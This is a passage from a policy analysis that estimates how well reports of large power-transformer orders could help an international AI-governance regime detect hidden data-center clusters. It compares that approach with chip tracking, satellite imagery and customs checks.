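In a simple model, the chance that a maker reports this owner's order drops from nearly 100 percent to nearly zero once free uncovered supply exceeds 1,500 MVA. In practice the drop would be less abrupt, because the owner might misjudge which makers report, or someone at an uncovered maker might tell a foreign government about the order. The authority could add to the owner's uncertainty by keeping some verification methods secret, which Baker and colleagues suggest so that unknown methods also deter violations. If one in five apparently uncovered makers secretly shared its orders,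 an owner who could not tell which ones did would face a 20 percent chance of being reported on a single order.

### How soon uncovered makers could fill one order

The growth of uncovered supply determines how long a regime can detect an owner of this kind. Suppose that uncovered makers start with 500 MVA of unsold capacity a year, and that this free supply grows by 20 percent annually. After *t* years it will be:

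free supply = 500 × 1.2^t

At 20% growth a year, it will triple to 1,500 MVA in about six years (ln 3 ÷ ln 1.2). Both inputs are illustrative and do not come from data on real makers. The table shows the years needed under other assumptions.

| Free supply at the start (MVA a year) | 10% annual growth | 20% annual growth | 40% annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 18.8 | 9.8 | 5.3 |
| 500 | 11.5 | 6.0 | 3.3 |
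| 1,000 | 4.3 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 1,500 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The starting value matters at least as much as the growth rate. Doubling the starting value from 500 to 1,000 MVA shortens the six years to 2.2, while doubling the growth rate from 20 to 40 percent shortens them to 3.3. A bigger order gives the authority more time. Free supply would take 8.6 years to reach the 2,400 MVA needed for a campus with fully duplicated power paths. The model also assumes that all the transformers have to come from a single year's free supply, but free supply over the first three years totals 1,820 MVA.

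Steady growth is the least realistic part of the model. Free supply is a maker's capacity minus its existing orders, so small changes in either can change free supply a lot. For example, makers with 10,000 MVA of capacity and 9,500 MVA of orders have 500 MVA of free supply. If capacity grows by 10 percent a year and orders by 5 percent, free supply rises to 1,025 MVA after one year and 1,626 MVA after two. If orders grow by 12 percent instead, free supply disappears in the third year.

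Better chips could shorten the six years more than new factories do. Scher and Thiergart estimate that chips' performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year. A cluster with a fixed amount of computing power therefore needs less electricity each year, and a smaller transformer order. If free supply stayed at 500 MVA, the order would shrink to that size in 2.3 years. With free supply also growing by 20 percent a year, the two would meet after 1.7 years:

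500 × 1.2^t = 1,500 ÷ 1.6^t

However, this applies only if the authority cares about a fixed amount of computing power. Scher and Thiergart note that whoever has the most computing power may still have the most capable AI systems, even as everyone's chips improve. If the authority mainly wants to find clusters that rival the largest of their day, the transformer order it has to look for may not shrink.

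To replace the illustrative inputs, an authority would need four figures from each uncovered maker: its capacity for units of the required rating, signed orders by delivery year, planned expansions, and the share of output it would sell to a new foreign buyer. It would also need a consistent definition of capacity, since South Korean makers' spare capacity in 2023 was 10,231 MVA on the trade commission's narrowest definition and 31,057 MVA on its broadest.

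Of the makers that a regime might miss, Astor has the best public figures. Even if its new plant opens a year late, the low estimate of its unsold capacity in 2027 and 2028 is about 3,500 MVA a year, more than twice the campus order. If Turkey stayed outside the regime, the model's result would be zero years, unless Astor had promised that capacity to existing customers.

### Why the reports could stay useful

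The campus needs only 300 MVA transformers, so the scarcity of companies that make the very largest ones gives the reports less lasting value than it might seem to. That scarcity would matter more if data centers moved to the highest voltages, as some of Hyosung's customers have.

Full order books are a stronger reason for now, because makers that monitoring doesn't cover cannot supply a hidden buyer if they have no free production slots. This constraint will weaken if the transformer shortage eases.

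Exports also leave customs records, even if the maker reports nothing. Wasil and colleagues describe a US program called Blue Lantern, which checks some arms exports before licensing, before shipment and after delivery. A similar check could confirm that a transformer had reached the substation named in its paperwork. But it would need the importing country's permission, which a government hiding its own cluster would be unlikely to give.

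The best argument for lasting value is that the reports could support other evidence. Suppose that satellites, informants and other sources give an authority a 60 percent chance of finding a cluster, and transformer reports alone give 30 percent. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (0.4 × 0.7) = 72 percent

Wasil and colleagues recommend combining imperfect methods for this reason. *aml for ai as a verification mechanism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies a similar idea to public records and suggests looking for matching signs in customs data, building permits, electrical equipment upgrades, grid connection requests, and job advertisements.

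Transformer reports and satellite images would complement each other fairly well. A maker could report an order before builders had cleared any land, and the images would later help show what the transformers were for. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends such images as an independent check because permits and company publications are not reliable enough alone. Analysts could also use each source to correct size estimates based on the other. If a site's cooling equipment suggested 700 MW but its transformers could serve 1,140 MW with one transformer in reserve, the owner might be planning a second phase.

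But the reports would begin to help only at about 57 MW, or 44,000 H100s, and satellites can detect smaller sites than that. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect data centers above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100s, when the owner makes no effort to hide them. That threshold comes from a single study, in which a classifier found every site above 10 MW and missed all those below it.

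Transformer reports would add more when the owner conceals the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s could then escape detection. The reports could help detect the larger clusters in that range. But an owner who works that hard to hide a site may well avoid covered makers too, so the 30 percent in the example above would probably be too high here.

Governments may also resist sharing the information. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) proposes checking a state's list of declared data centers against information about its power infrastructure. It warns that details of a power grid are strategically valuable, and that an outside inspector could learn more than the check requires. Reports covering every large transformer would raise the same concern, since some will go to substations that serve military bases.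 A report limited to data center orders would reveal less, but it would miss transformers that a utility bought in its own name.

### Chinese capacity came before the recent spread

If China stays outside the regime, most of the damage to monitors' ability to find a single cluster came before the recent growth in South Korea, India and Turkey. In 2021 China exported $892 million of transformers above 10 MVA, equal to about 55 campus orders at 2023 import prices, although some of the exports were units below 60 MVA. An owner willing to buy Chinese equipment needed only a small part of that supply.

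China's total capacity is far larger than its exports. Christoffersen's estimates imply about 1.5 million MVA, and the campus order is 0.1 percent of that. Even if that capacity estimate were ten times too high, a Chinese owner would need only 1 percent of domestic capacity, so new factories in Turkey or India make almost no difference to that owner.

An outside government could still look for indirect signs of what Chinese makers are doing. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a 2025 report predicting that foreign buyers will wait longer for Chinese transformers and generators as China diverts them to its own data centers. A sudden delay affecting only exports would be weak evidence of data center construction in China, since it would be hard to distinguish from the ordinary shortage, and it would not reveal any particular site.

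The recent spread of manufacturing matters more if China joins the monitoring regime. A regime of the United States, its allies and China would have left at most 29.1 percent of 2023 exports uncovered, or about $2 billion of transformers, equal to roughly 125 campus orders. Some of those exports came from countries that might join or from plants whose owners would have to report, such as GE Vernova's in Mexico. Even so, a data center owner avoiding the regime would probably have had some choice of supplier before Indian makers began winning large foreign orders. More Indian exports would widen that choice, as would Turkish exports if Turkey stayed out.

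The recent spread also matters for owners who cannot use Chinese equipment, perhaps because the local utility refuses to connect it. A new independent supplier in a country outside the regime could give them their first realistic way to avoid a report.

### Tracking chips instead

Chip tracking faces less of this problem because fewer companies make AI chips and the equipment used to produce them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. The market for those machines therefore has an HHI of 10,000, and the memory market has an HHI of at least 3,333. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the supply chain to remain concentrated in the coming years.

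This gives governments a fallback they lack with transformers. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if tracking failed, governments could halt production of new AI chips, because only a handful of plants would have to stop. Halting production of large transformers would mean stopping hundreds of plants and would leave power grids without replacements.

Scher and Thiergart prefer chip tracking to searching for data centers for three reasons, and all three apply to transformer orders:

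- **Small sites can work together.** Even if splitting a cluster among sites too small to need a large power transformer cost 30 percent more than using one site, a government could afford it.
- **Chips are closer to what an agreement would restrict.** Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that more than 80 percent of data center power goes to uses other than AI. Large transformers are less specific still, since most of them serve ordinary grids.
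- **The chip supply chain is narrow.** Governments could follow the supply of AI chips by watching fewer than 20 fabrication plants.

The first reason is especially important because proposed agreements set such low limits. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban any group of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside monitored facilities, and would also ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. A site small enough to run from a transformer below 60 MVA could hold 44,000 H100s. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, about 40 percent of the peak rate, the site would exceed the training limit in 16 hours. Transformer reports are therefore far too coarse to enforce such a treaty, whoever makes the transformers.

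In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of eight proposals, chip tracking is more common than power monitoring. Seven include a registry of chip locations, six would track chip production, and five would monitor power consumption.

The comparison has no category for power equipment orders, but four of the eight proposals contain ideas broad enough to include transformers, though none of the passages mentions them. Three of these ideas, already described, are to use suppliers' information, customs records and data on power infrastructure. In the fourth, Scher and Thiergart propose that intelligence agencies track spending on chips and "other data center components".

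Scher and Thiergart still recommend monitoring data center construction as well as chips, and transformer orders could fill a gap in chip tracking. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but had identified the facilities housing only 15 percent. A chip's sales record may identify the owner but not the location, and the owner can move the chip later. A large transformer is much harder to move, and its delivery plan usually lists the site.

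The two methods could still fail together. China makes both AI chips and large transformers, so it could withhold both kinds of record if it were hiding a cluster of its own. Combining two methods helps most when they fail for different reasons, as they might if a private company smuggled its chips but bought its transformers normally.

Old transformer orders could be more useful than new ones for finding chips that already exist. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if governments tracked every new chip, they would need to search for hidden clusters only once, when the agreement began. Many of those clusters would already have their transformers, and the makers might still have the specifications and delivery plans. Owners who placed those orders before anyone proposed a reporting regime had no reason to avoid particular makers, so the formula for an owner who ignores the regime would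 apply. Based on 2023 export shares, the chance that a covered maker filled a given export order would be about 45 percent if only the United States and its allies opened their makers' records, and 71 percent if China did too.
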